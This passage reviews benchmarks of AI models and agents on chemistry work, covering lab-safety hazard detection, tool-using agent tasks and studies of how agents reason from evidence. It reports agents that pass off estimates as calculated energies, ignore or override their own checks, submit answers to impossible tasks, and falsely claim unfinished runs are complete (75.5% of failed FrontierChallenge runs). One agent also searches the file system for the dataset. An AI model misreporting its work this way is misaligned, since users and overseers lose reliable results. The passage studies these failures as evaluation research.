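An unchecked mistake about laboratory safety can injure someone. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 765 multiple-choice questions on laboratory safety, 133 of them with images, and 404 descriptions of laboratory scenes with open-ended questions. The model had to list the hazards in a scene for one kind of open-ended question and predict the consequences of an unsafe action for another.

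GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. No model reached 70% on listing hazards, and the models did worse on chemistry than on biology or physics. They were best at naming the most common hazards (70% on average) and worst at identifying how people might misuse equipment or materials (53%). Giving GPT-4o ChemCrow's tools made no significant difference, and adding a search through safety documents lowered most models' scores.

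In one scene, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. GPT-4o's answer listed flammable vapour, open containers and faulty temperature control, all of which can cause a fire, but omitted burns from hot containers and the harm from breathing the vapour. An expert reviewer noted that the answer kept repeating the same severe danger and neglected the others.

GPT-4o-mini had the top score on listing hazards, 67.85%, which was higher than the larger GPT-4o's because its longer lists gave it more chances to match the expected answers. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, GPT-4o moved ahead.

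This score does not count the false alarms in a long list. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measured both false alarms and misses. It set 164 tasks in scenes of a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, photographed with a robot's cameras. GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors that human annotators had marked, but only 42% of the factors it named were on their list. Someone reading its warnings would have had to pick out the real dangers from a larger number of doubtful ones.

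LABSHIELD also has 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. GPT-5.2 scored 76% on these and 54% on the open tasks, while people with training in the field scored 92% and 87%. The two scores measure different things, so the model's 22-point drop is hard to interpret alone. But the people dropped only five points, so stricter marking cannot explain most of the model's drop. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 73.2% on the multiple-choice questions but differed by almost ten points on the open tasks, so the multiple-choice score would not have helped anyone choose between them.

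In the more dangerous scenes, the correct response was to stop and alert someone or to refuse the task. GPT-5.2 rated 33% of these scenes as less dangerous than they were, compared with 23% for Gemini 3 Pro and 5.5% for the people. Models often overlooked transparent glassware but recognised it better in sharper images. A robot may knock over a beaker it does not detect, even if its model has detailed knowledge of the liquid inside.

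One missed hazard can matter more than many correct answers because each hazard needs its own precaution. A fume hood that protects against vapour does not prevent burns from a hot flask. Suppose a procedure has five hazards and a model has a 68% chance of finding each, roughly the best score on LabSafety Bench. If the misses are independent, the model finds all five only 15% of the time. Even at 95% per hazard, it misses at least one in 23% of procedures. Correct warnings can add to the danger, because a student who reads four sensible ones has little reason to look for a fifth.

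Hazards also differ in severity, but LabSafety Bench's average counts a missed burn hazard and a missed explosion hazard equally. LABSHIELD is more useful on this point because it reports the dangerous scenes separately. Developers have since replaced the models tested on both benchmarks, so the gaps may well have narrowed.

### Question formats, leaked questions and practical work

Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade, but they are also too easy to pass because a model can guess. About 91% of ChemBench's questions have this format. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 86.55% corresponds to answering about 82% without guessing. A model that can rule out two of the options on the remaining questions scores even higher. Laboratory work doesn't come with a list of options, and coming up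 with the right one may be the hardest part.

Open-ended answers are again hard to grade. Runcie and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's score rose from 24% to 50% when they used a better program to extract its answers, because the model often ignored the required format. In LABSHIELD, GPT-4o graded the plans and gave its own an average of 78%, but only 33% of them agreed with the experts' plans. Human plans averaged 88%, and 85% of them agreed with the experts' plans. The grader was probably too lenient with the models, since the gap was so much smaller for people, although a plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe.

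A model can also score high because the test leaked, meaning that its questions and answers got into the model's training data. Mirza and colleagues put a marker string in their files so that developers can find and exclude them, but this works only if developers look for it. ChemIQ's program can generate new questions if the old ones may have leaked. Other testers keep their questions secret. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved 60% of its general index to tests with private questions or hidden answers.

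Leakage does not always distort a score by much. Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones, so publication gave the models no visible advantage on that test. A subtler problem in chemistry is that even a new question may concern a molecule whose properties are widely published. A model that can recall those properties is useful for known compounds, but its score is a poor guide to how it will perform on compounds nobody has made.

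Written tests are good evidence of what a model knows, and of how confident it is when the testers ask, but they are weak evidence of how it will perform on longer work. Each question is independent and supplies the relevant facts, so an early mistake cannot affect a later answer, and the model never has to decide what to measure. The model also does not handle instruments, and in one trial skill at answering questions did not carry over to operating a microscope. Even in LABSHIELD, the models received pictures from four cameras already pointing at the hazard, whereas an agent running a reaction overnight would first have to decide to check the bench.

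## Tests in which agents use chemical software

A chemist who works with software has to choose a program, set it up correctly and decide whether to believe the output. The broadest test of agents on such work is Crucible Bench, which *Crucible* introduced in November 2026. It has 1,078 tasks from all four stages of the design-make-test-analyse cycle. Agents can call 75 chemical tools, including quantum-chemistry programs, a retrosynthesis planner and a simulator for liquid-handling robots. The developers ran 14 models three times on every task. Each model worked alone in a simple loop, with a limit of 10 to 100 tool calls per task. Programs rather than language models graded the answers.

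### Scoring rules and results

For structure elucidation, the agent receives spectra and submits up to three structures, but only the first counts. The grader checks which atoms are bonded to which and ignores their arrangement in space, so a molecule and its mirror image get the same score. For retrosynthesis, the agent submits up to ten routes whose starting materials come from a list of 13,432 available chemicals. It gets full credit if one route is identical to the route in a patent, and none otherwise.

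A predicted yield must be within 10 percentage points of the measured one. A calculated energy must be within 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) of an accurate reference value, or within 2 kcal/mol for a reaction's energy barrier. The energy limits are strict because, at room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the energy difference between two compounds changes their predicted ratio at equilibrium about fivefold. The agent has only 5 to 30 minutes of computing time for most of these tasks, so it can't simply pick the most accurate method.

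GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest overall score, 0.545 out of 1. The lowest was 0.302. Scores varied even more between kinds of task:

| Task | Number of tasks | GLM-5.3 | Best of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule that meets constraints | 163 | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| Plan a synthesis (retrosynthesis) | 100 | 0.200 | 0.310 |
| Choose reaction conditions | 150 | 0.427 | 0.453 |
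| Predict a yield | 50 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Turn a written procedure into a structured protocol | 100 | 0.702 | 0.715 |
| Optimise a reaction | 50 | 0.333 | 0.464 |
| Calculate conformer and reaction energies | 70 | 0.629 | 0.814 |
| Calculate hydration energies and acidities | 70 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Calculate reaction barriers | 35 | 0.771 | 0.829 |
| Run or analyse molecular dynamics | 20 | 0.590 | 0.648 |
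| Structure elucidation | 150 | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Interpret other instrument data | 120 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The best score for yield prediction was 0.26, from GPT-oss-20b, which came second to last overall. An agent that answered 83% every time would get the same score.

The protocol scores look good partly because the grader gives partial credit. In one task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to encode a procedure that used 2,6-dimethylmorpholine as both reactant and solvent. It wrote the text string for a dimethylpiperidine instead. A tool returned a formula with no oxygen, which morpholines contain, but the agent did not notice. The protocol still scored 0.54, although a robot that followed it would have run a different reaction. An average score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that 70% of the protocols are usable.

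### Optimisation

In the optimisation tasks, the agent looks for the conditions that give the highest yield. It picks a combination of ligand, base and solvent or additive, and the software returns the yield that chemists measured for that combination in a published experiment. If the agent's best yield is y, the highest yield in the dataset is y_max, and the expected best yield from the same number of random picks is y_rand, the score is

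(y − y_rand) / (y_max − y_rand),

with negative values set to zero. A score of 0.33 therefore means that the agent got a third of the way from random search to the best possible result.

GLM-5.3-Flash scored zero on one of these tasks, in which it could run 20 experiments to search 264 conditions for the highest yield from a palladium-catalysed coupling. It compared the base P2Et with another base only once, using a single additive, and P2Et gave a yield of 20% against 31% for the other base. It then used the other base in all 13 remaining experiments and reached a best yield of 49%, below the 53% expected from random search. The highest yield in the dataset was 69%, and the four best conditions all used P2Et.

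Chemical knowledge may have lowered scores on some tasks. In most of the Suzuki couplings, the simple ligand triphenylphosphine gave the highest average yield, but the three models with the best overall scores rarely tried it. They usually started with XPhos or SPhos, more elaborate ligands that chemists often recommend, and scored lower on these tasks than most of the other models. Ling-3.0-Flash, which came twelfth overall, had the highest optimisation score.

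### When tools help

Without tools, GLM-5.3's overall score fell from 0.545 to 0.239. All 14 models scored higher with tools, by 0.15 to 0.33. Some of the gain was inevitable, because 70 of the tasks require running an optimisation or producing simulation files, which an agent cannot do without tools. Those tasks account for less than a tenth of GLM-5.3's gain.

An earlier study, *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), found that tools greatly improved accuracy on specialised tasks but usually lowered scores on exam questions. It tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without 29 tools. With tools, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 12% to 78% at predicting reaction products and from 0% to 42% at predicting the starting materials for a compound. On the exam questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 80.5% to 71.0% on high school and college chemistry, and Claude's fell from 52.3% to 45.9%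 on graduate questions, although Claude gained five points on college-level calculations.

A chemist helped Yu and colleagues classify GPT-4o's errors. On the specialised tasks, over 99% came from the tools, mostly from imperfect prediction models. On the high school and college questions, over 90% were reasoning errors, typically a small mistake partway through a sound method. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and reading their output distracted the model from the question.

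The two studies' results therefore differ mostly because their tasks differ. Nearly all the tasks in *Crucible* resemble the specialised ones. A model can answer an exam question by reasoning, but it can't calculate a reaction energy to within 1 kcal/mol without software. The models in *Crucible* are also newer, and the developers chose only models that support tool calls and extended reasoning, which may have reduced the distraction. *Crucible* has no exam questions, so it can't separate these two explanations. But in 2024 the same two models did better with tools on one kind of task and mostly worse on the other, so the type of task must matter.

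Some evidence also supports the distraction theory. Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli (2026), in *ChemGraph as an agentic framework for computational chemistry workflows*, tested older models on simulations of increasing length. GPT-4o-mini scored above 80% on tasks that needed only a few tool calls, but 40% and 49% on two kinds of reaction calculation that needed many more. As the record filled with coordinates and energies, models began to confuse one molecule's data with another's. When Pham and colleagues gave each molecule to a separate agent, GPT-4o-mini's scores rose to 87% on both kinds of calculation, and GPT-4o, which had scored above 83%, reached 100%.

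Models have probably come to need simple tools less since then. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked models for properties such as molecular weight and the number of rings without giving them tools. Claude Opus 5 averaged 96% at its highest reasoning setting.

### Ignored warnings

Across the 14 models, *Crucible* counts 9,587 answers that did not receive full credit. In many of the published traces, the agent had already found evidence that its answer was wrong.

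GLM-5.3 had to predict the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction in the presence of an isoxazole. It considered whether this additive might poison the catalyst, but dismissed the idea as "speculative" and predicted 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. All the models tended to predict yields that were too high. For reactions that yielded less than 20%, only one of 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points, and every model's average prediction was above the average measured yield. One reason may be that chemists mostly publish reactions that work. Another is that the tools provided little relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made seven tool calls, including a search of the file system for the dataset, before predicting 88% for a reaction that yielded 1%. None of the calls returned anything about yields.

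In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared the energies of two conformers, which are shapes that one molecule can take when its bonds rotate. It planned eight calculations, but the software rejected four because they would have exceeded the time limit. The model wrote that its results were "not enough for CBS", the complete-basis-set limit, which is the value a calculation approaches as it describes the electrons in more detail. It then made up for the missing results by scaling a correction from the other conformer and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value. In another task, MiMo-V2.6-Flash used up its computing time without obtaining a single energy. It submitted +7.0 kcal/mol based on general knowledge of chemical bonds, but the correct value was −4.8.

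An estimate can be useful if the reader knows it is one. The agents submitted only a number, so anyone who saw just the answer would have taken it for a calculated energy. This is partly due to the benchmark's design, which calls for a single number and scores both blank and wrong answers as zero.

In seven design tasks, no molecule can satisfy all the constraints, and an agent gets full credit for reporting this. In 90 of 98 attempts, agents submitted a molecule anyway, sometimes after concluding that a constraint "cannot be satisfied". Failing all seven tasks lowers a model's overall score by less than 0.01. In a laboratory, the same behavior could lead to the synthesis of a compound that does not meet the request.

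Agents also overrode their own checks. In a structure elucidation task, a tool showed that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's preferred structure did not match the molecular formula given in the question, so the structure could not be right. The agent still ranked it first as the "most plausible real compound" and put a candidate with the correct formula second.

### Calculations that finish with a wrong answer

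A quantum-chemistry program usually starts from a rough description of a molecule's electrons and refines it repeatedly until the energy stops changing. The calculation has then converged, meaning the program has found a solution to the equations it received, but those equations may be wrong for the molecule. Oxygen gas, for example, has two unpaired electrons. If a user specifies that all its electrons are paired, the program can still converge and return a plausible energy for the wrong state of the molecule.

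The choice of method can cause the same problem. One task in *Crucible* is to calculate the energy barrier for replacing the fluorine atom in fluoromethane with a hydroxide ion. Programs build the electron distribution from a set of mathematical functions called a basis set. A negative ion holds its extra electron loosely, so the basis set needs "diffuse" functions that extend far from the atoms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left them out, although a tool had listed a basis set that includes them. The main calculations all finished normally and gave a barrier of −12.7 kcal/mol. The reference value is −2.7, which is negative because the starting point is two separate molecules that attract each other as they approach. An error of 10 kcal/mol in a barrier changes the predicted reaction rate at room temperature by a factor of about 20 million. The agent identified the problem itself, but only after it had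 used up its remaining computing time on other calculations.

Simple checks can also pass when the chemistry is wrong. MiMo-V2.6-Flash correctly thought of the catalyst DMAP for one reaction but wrote the text string for an isomer with a group attached at a different position. It then ran the string through a program, which correctly confirmed that the molecule was valid. In a structure elucidation task, GLM-5.3-Flash put a fluorine atom in the wrong place on a ring. An expected signal was missing from the NMR data, and the agent attributed this to how the data had been generated. Its one tool call compared only the formula and the numbers of carbon and hydrogen atoms, which are the same wherever the fluorine is.

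GLM-5.3-Flash found the right answer to one simulation task but didn't submit it. The task was to measure how far a small molecule moved relative to a protein. Such simulations treat the contents of a box as repeating in all directions, so a protein that crosses one edge can appear in two pieces. The agent noticed that the protein was split, corrected the data and found movements of up to 0.23 nanometres. But it wrongly guessed that the benchmark's reference came from uncorrected data, so it submitted the uncorrected file, with movements of up to 2.27 nanometres.

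Zhang, Felix and colleagues (2026) found in *CompMat-Bench* that agents also overlook abnormal values in otherwise normal output. One of their tasks is a chain of calculations on the magnetic material chromium nitride. An intermediate step represents the electrons by functions concentrated around the atoms, and the program prints how widely each function spreads. In 9 of the 15 failed runs, the spread was four to eight times its value in the successful runs, or part of the procedure had not converged. Each time, the agents continued to the next calculation, and their final values were off by up to 116%. An experienced researcher would have recognised the problem from the printed output.

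Running the software removes one group of errors. Zhang and colleagues classified the failures of three agents and found 18 cases of incorrect software usage, all in tasks where the agent wrote input files without running them. In longer tasks, where the agents ran the programs themselves, they could correct inputs that failed. Of the 50 failed runs on these tasks, 38 were due to scientific errors and 11 of the other 12 ran out of time. Error messages help an agent fix mistakes that stop a program, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones that produce no error message.

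### How often the errors are silent

Few studies count how many wrong results come with a visible sign of failure. Park and colleagues did so for Paimon, their system for simulating materials, in which one agent plans the work and others run the individual programs. Human experts graded 50 simulation scripts for three tasks and sorted the errors into benign, loud and silent.

The mix of silent and loud errors depended on the task. With the basic agent, all five graded scripts for measuring the movement of lithium ions had silent errors, because the wrong drift option is still a valid command. In a simulation of copper atoms landing on a surface, the main difficulty was defining the region where new atoms appear, and a badly placed region makes the simulation fail visibly. With the strongest models, two of the five graded scripts for this task had loud errors and none had silent ones. For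 thermal conductivity, every silent error came from one missing command option. Across 100 scripts per setup, the pass rate on that task rose from 42% to 72% when a second model marked the relevant passages of the manual, and to 95% when a committee of models also reviewed the scripts.

Park and colleagues then ran a complete simulation of lithium in battery electrolytes 30 times. Paimon produced 22 clean results, four with benign errors, four with silent errors and none with loud errors. A single GPT-5 agent with the same knowledge and tools produced 17 acceptable results, 12 silent errors and one loud error. Across the two systems, 16 of the 17 results with serious errors looked plausible, so a user who relied on crashes or absurd values to spot errors would have missed them.

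In four of Paimon's runs, only a warning to the user separated a benign error from a silent one. The instructions told the agent to extend the simulation if the data did not fit a straight line well enough. In these runs the fit was slightly too poor, but the agent reported the result without extending the simulation, possibly because the user had asked for a "quick" one. Park and colleagues counted the error as benign in the three runs where the agent warned the user that the fit was inadequate, and as silent in the fourth, where it gave no warning.

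These figures come from one type of calculation and a model that is more than a year old. Each system had only 30 runs, so the rate of silent errors could be from about 5% to 30% for Paimon and 25% to 58% for the single agent. Park and colleagues also note that a better single agent may be possible. However, none of these limitations suggests that serious errors are usually visible.

### Weaknesses of the benchmark

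The retrosynthesis score in *Crucible* is hard to interpret because workable alternatives to the patent route get no credit. Both DeepSeek models lost credit more often for valid routes that differed from the patent than for unusable ones. GLM-5.3-Flash got full credit on one target by submitting several routes that differed only in the reagent for one step. The third matched the patent, but the first two had also passed the grader's validity check. The share of usable routes is therefore probably higher than the best score of 0.31, but how much higher is unknown because the validity check is a program and nobody ran the reactions.

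Some scores of zero have little to do with chemistry. GLM-5.3 found ten valid routes to another target and saved them in a file, but it misplaced a bracket when retyping all 13,097 characters into its answer, so the grader could not read the answer. A laboratory would easily notice this error and lose little more than time.

The reference answers can be incomplete too. One patent procedure consists of stirring a mixture for an hour, filtering off the solid, washing it and drying it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash listed all four operations and lost points because the reference listed only filtering and washing. The records for reaction conditions are similarly incomplete because they list only what one chemist used, and other conditions may also work.

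The scores could also be too high because all the tasks come from published datasets, so models may have seen some of the answers in training. The agents work offline, which prevents them from looking up answers but not from recalling them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly guessed which published dataset its yield question came from, though it evidently could not recall the answer. *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (2026), an article on agents in computational chemistry, adds that models and agents change too quickly for anyone to compare them fairly.

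*Crucible* also gives little information about consistency. Overall scores barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.015, but the paper does not report how often a model solved the same task in all three runs. The scores for individual kinds of task seem to come from single runs. Where tasks were graded right or wrong, every score corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which would rarely happen with averages over three runs.

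### Results from the leading closed models

*Crucible* did not test the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so 0.545 is probably well below what the best agents could achieve. The clearest evidence for this comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose 94 tasks use similar software and are also graded by programs. Among the seven models with a full set of results, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the two best in *Crucible*, tied for last on single tasks with full instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol came first and Gemini 4 Argon second. The best of all nine models they tested passed 92 of the 94 tasks.

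Those tasks were short, and the instructions often specified the method. In harder tests, agents had to carry out a series of calculations with less guidance. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 21 of 24 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 18 and GLM-5.3 in 13.

The stronger models were also more consistent. Zhang and colleagues ran three agents five times on each of 20 short tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of its runs and got 17 tasks right every time, which makes it close to predictable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 62% and got only seven tasks right every time, with mixed results on 11 others. All three agents failed one task in the same way. The task involved a material with six types of atom, but the manual's example had only two. The agents copied the form of the example in all 15 attempts, so a vote among them would not have caught the error.

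Closed models have done much worse at predicting whether a reaction will work. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, who work at the automated-chemistry company Onepot AI, tested 12 models on unpublished results from the company's laboratory. The models had no tools, but the tools in *Crucible* did not predict yields either, so the two tests are fairly similar. A simple statistical model did better than every language model on seven of eight types of reaction, and Claude Opus 5 beat it on the eighth. The comparison favours the statistical model, which had learned from the company's own data. But the language models had two familiar weaknesses: most of them, apart from the Claude models, were too optimistic, and more reasoning did not noticeably help. No language model was significantly better than chance at choosing which of two catalysts worked, although with only 95 pairs a model would have had to get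 about 60% right for the difference to be significant.

*FrontierChallenge* (2026), from the AI company Apodex, sets a stricter standard. It has 97 tasks, mostly in chemistry and materials science, and an agent passes a task only if it delivers all the required reports, tables, figures and code and they meet every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did best, with 20 passes each, and Claude Opus 5 had 17. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's average partial-progress score was 88 out of 100. In analytical chemistry, the best average partial-progress score was also about 88, but no agent passed more than one of the 23 tasks. An agent can fail because of a missing file or a wrong concentration, so the pass rate does not show how many scientific results were wrong.

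The agents' own reports did not reliably indicate whether the work was complete. For the ten models that ran in the Claude Code scaffold, 75.5% of the runs that did not pass ended with a claim that the task was finished.

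## Studies of how agents reason from evidence

An agent can reach a correct answer from the data, from memory or by a lucky guess, and a record of its steps is a better guide to which than its final report. In April 2026, Ríos-García and colleagues published a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in Corral, their framework for giving agents scientific tasks and recording every step. They counted successes and, in a sample of runs, examined how the agents got from evidence to conclusions. They concluded that agents can carry out scientific workflows but do not reason in the way that makes science self-correcting.

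### Eight kinds of task

In three of Corral's eight domains, the agent has to identify something hidden by choosing its own measurements. Retrosynthesis requires planning, and the other four mostly require following a known kind of procedure. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the three models.

| Domain | What the agent does | Success rate, easiest version first |
|---|---|---|
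| Inorganic qualitative analysis | Identifies dissolved metal ions | 60%, 46%, 28% |
| Structure elucidation | Identifies a molecule from its spectra | 42%, 39% |
| Circuit inference | Works out a hidden network of resistors | 73% |
| Retrosynthesis | Plans a route within a budget | 85%, 50%, 38% |
| Atomic force microscopy | Operates a microscope and analyses the images | 100%, 40%, 0%, 0% |
| Molecular simulation | Simulates a material and calculates a property | 53%, 70% |
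| Surface construction | Builds a model of a molecule on a catalyst | 100% |
| Property prediction | Trains a statistical model on known materials | 73% |

The other two models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model worked in two scaffolds. One, ReAct, has the model write down its thoughts before each action, as ChemCrow did. The scores above come from ReAct. The other lets the model request tools in a structured format without asking for an explanation. Both scaffolds are simple, with a single growing history and a limit of 20 to 40 model calls per task.

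### Identifying dissolved ions

Inorganic qualitative analysis is a standard exercise in which chemistry students identify the metal ions in a solution. In Corral, the agent can add reagents, filter off any solid, measure the pH and do a flame test, which shows what colour the solution gives a flame. Software calculates the results from thermodynamic data. The sample is limited and each flame test uses 1 millilitre, so an unnecessary test can leave too little for a useful one later.

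The easiest version has three to five candidate ions with distinct reactions. The hardest has at least 15, including some that react alike, such as silver (Ag⁺) and mercury(II) (Hg²⁺). To tell these apart, the agent needs an experiment whose outcome depends on which explanation is true. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) calls this a discriminating experiment. Adding chloride is one example, because silver forms a white solid while mercury(II) chloride stays dissolved, whereas adding sulfide produces a black solid with either ion.

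The difference is easy to express in odds. After a test,

new odds of silver = old odds × P(result if silver) / P(result if mercury).

Adding sulfide produces a black solid about as often with silver as with mercury, so seeing one barely changes the odds between them. If adding chloride produced a white solid in 98% of tests on silver and, through contamination, in 2% of tests on mercury, seeing that solid would change even odds to 49 to 1 in favor of silver.

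The order of the tests matters too. If the sample might contain both ions, the agent can add chloride first, filter off the silver as a white solid, and then add sulfide to the clear liquid, where a black solid points to mercury. If it adds sulfide first, it uses up part of the sample and gets a black solid that could contain either metal or both. Several other metals among the 15 candidates also form black sulfides, so the agent has to plan a sequence of such tests.

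An agent scores only if its entire list of ions is correct. On the hardest version, GPT-4o never succeeded and GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 2% of the time. When the team tested the steps of these problems separately, Claude got 64% of them right, so it could often do individual steps of an analysis that it could not complete.

### From traces to graphs

To study the agents' reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues turned traces into graphs. They used only ReAct runs, because these contain written thoughts, and annotated 619 of them, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment (an interpretation of evidence) and commitment (a conclusion that the agent holds to without full support). In a second pass, it linked these items, recording, for example, that a test addressed a hypothesis,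 that evidence contradicted a hypothesis, or that a new hypothesis replaced an old one. It had to support every label and link with a quotation from the trace.

In the silver example, a sound run would produce a chain from the hypothesis "silver is present" to the test "add chloride" to the evidence "no solid forms". That evidence would contradict the hypothesis, and an update would lead to a new hypothesis. Software then searched the graphs for chains like this and for missing links. Evidence with no link to any later judgment, hypothesis or commitment counted as ignored, and a hypothesis with no link to a test counted as an untested claim.

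In one run on structure elucidation, Claude requested a list of possible structures for the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and received 20, including the correct one, but then guessed structures one by one without using the list. In another run, Claude proposed an isopropyl ester, in which two equivalent methyl groups should give an NMR signal from six hydrogens, but the measured signal came from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulated spectrum and submitted the ester anyway. Agents in *Crucible* overruled their own checks in much the same way.

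The table shows the share of traces that contained each pattern at least once. The figures for individual models are averages over the domains.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief update in the whole run | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
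| Contradiction left unresolved | – | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Several tests converging on one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

### How to read the rates

The 68% figure is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one piece of evidence unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The annotator labelled every tool result as evidence, even a list of files. If an agent receives 20 results and has a 5.5% chance of failing to use each one, 68% of its runs will contain at least one unused result. Claude, the most successful model, may have the highest rate because it made more tool calls than the other models and so had more results to overlook. The rate also treats an unused list of files, which does no harm, the same as an unused spectrum, which can lead to the wrong molecule.

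The 26% figure is the share of all traces in which an agent revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence, not the share of refuted hypotheses that agents revised. An agent that starts with the right hypothesis has nothing to revise, so some of the 71% of runs without a belief update may not have needed one. In Claude's traces, revision after refutation was more common than an unresolved contradiction (41% to 23%), so Claude often responded to contrary evidence, though GPT-4o did so less often.

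Science News describes untested claims as claims without any supporting evidence, but the definition concerns what the agent does after making a claim. In Ríos-García and colleagues' example, Claude had evidence from NMR signals when it inferred an acetyl group and two linked CH₂ groups. It then moved on to mass spectrometry instead of simulating a spectrum to check the inference. A chemist might object that a mass spectrum can also count against a proposed structure.

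The text and table in the paper's appendix disagree on some of these rates. For example, the rate of revision after refutation in Claude's traces is 4% in the text but 41% in the table. The table matches the overall figures, so the text is probably left over from an earlier version of the analysis.

### The model and the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues wanted to know whether better software around the model could fix these problems. They first gave the models separate multiple-choice questions on the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain requires. From the answers they estimated each model's abilities with a formula from educational testing,

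P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A second statistical model then predicted the success of agent runs from these abilities, the scaffold, the amount of tool documentation and the difficulty of the task. The base model, chiefly through its reasoning ability, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

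They conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the reasoning. But the scaffold had a large effect on one model, despite its small share overall. Averaged over the 17 versions of the tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 4% of the time in ReAct and 32% with structured tool calls, compared with 53% and 49% for Claude and 22% and 20% for GPT-4o. Responses in the wrong format affected 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces, and the team did not try to repair them. The statistical analysis could not represent this difference between models because it estimated one average effect for each scaffold, with no term for how well a scaffold suits a particular model.

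The variance shares also depend on which models and scaffolds the team chose to compare. The three models differed widely in ability, while the two scaffolds were both minimal. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* reports a later test with newer models, in which five models averaged 67.4% with OpenCode, the more capable scaffold, and 60.5% with ReAct. Running the models as agents, instead of only prompting them, raised the GPT-5.5 family's scores by 6.6 to 9.4 points but lowered Grok 4.20's by about eight. Park and colleagues' materials simulation system improved far more than this when they changed the software around the model. The scaffold can therefore greatly affect whether a task succeeds. The variance shares measure only success, so they do not show whether a scaffold can also make an agent weigh evidence better.

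### Continuing from an earlier run

Another experiment tested whether a good start would help. The team took a trace from an earlier successful run, replayed part of it, including the tool calls, in the agent's history, and let the agent continue. In some trials the agent received the first one or two steps, and in others it received all but the last one or two.

In the domains that follow a known procedure, agents succeeded more often when given just one or two good steps. In structure elucidation, ion identification and retrosynthesis, they improved only when given nearly the whole run. Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness is in the base model, not in the context it works from. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the first steps of a structure elucidation are usually requests for spectra, which the agent would have made anyway, while a nearly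 complete run may already contain the answer.

When agents continued from the late steps of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less in structure elucidation and ion identification, but stayed at 40% or more in property prediction. A chemist who sees an agent go wrong on an identification task would therefore do better to start a new run than to let the agent continue.

The same experiment produced the figures for pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts succeed. In the hardest domains it fell below 10% by the fourth attempt. With early steps from a successful run, it still fell below 5% within four to six attempts. These values probably owe something to the choice of tasks. The earlier runs came from tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which excludes any task they always solved. If success rates are spread evenly over that range, the expected value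 is

pass^k = (0.8^(k+1) − 0.2^(k+1)) / (0.6(k + 1)),

or 11% for four attempts and 5% for six, close to what the team measured. Pass^k over all tasks may be higher. But it cannot exceed the first-attempt success rate, which in structure elucidation was 42% at best.

### A model as annotator

The graphs' accuracy depends on the annotations, and a language model annotated the traces, including its own. Three experts therefore reviewed 25 of the annotated traces. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of labels and links, and with each other on 92.6%.

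These percentages look better than they are, because the experts judged nearly every label to be correct. If two reviewers each mark a random 96% of the labels as correct, they will agree about 92% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.067, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version adjusted for such lopsided data, which came to 0.853. The experts found few wrong labels and rarely agreed on which ones were wrong.

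A more serious problem is that evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing. The annotator had instructions to omit any link it was uncertain about, which makes evidence look ignored more often. An expert checking whether the existing links are correct may not notice a missing one. The annotator also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed cases in which an agent used a result much later.

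Experts also labelled the steps of 773 traces by hand, using different categories, which provides some independent evidence. They marked 973 steps as wrong reasoning and 1,465 as repeating tool calls without taking in new information. They found only 176 places where an agent recognised a dead end and changed its approach, which supports the conclusion that agents rarely change course. But they also counted 1,433 attempts to validate a result, compared with 276 places where a necessary check was missing, so the agents did check their work fairly often.

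### Written thoughts and actual causes

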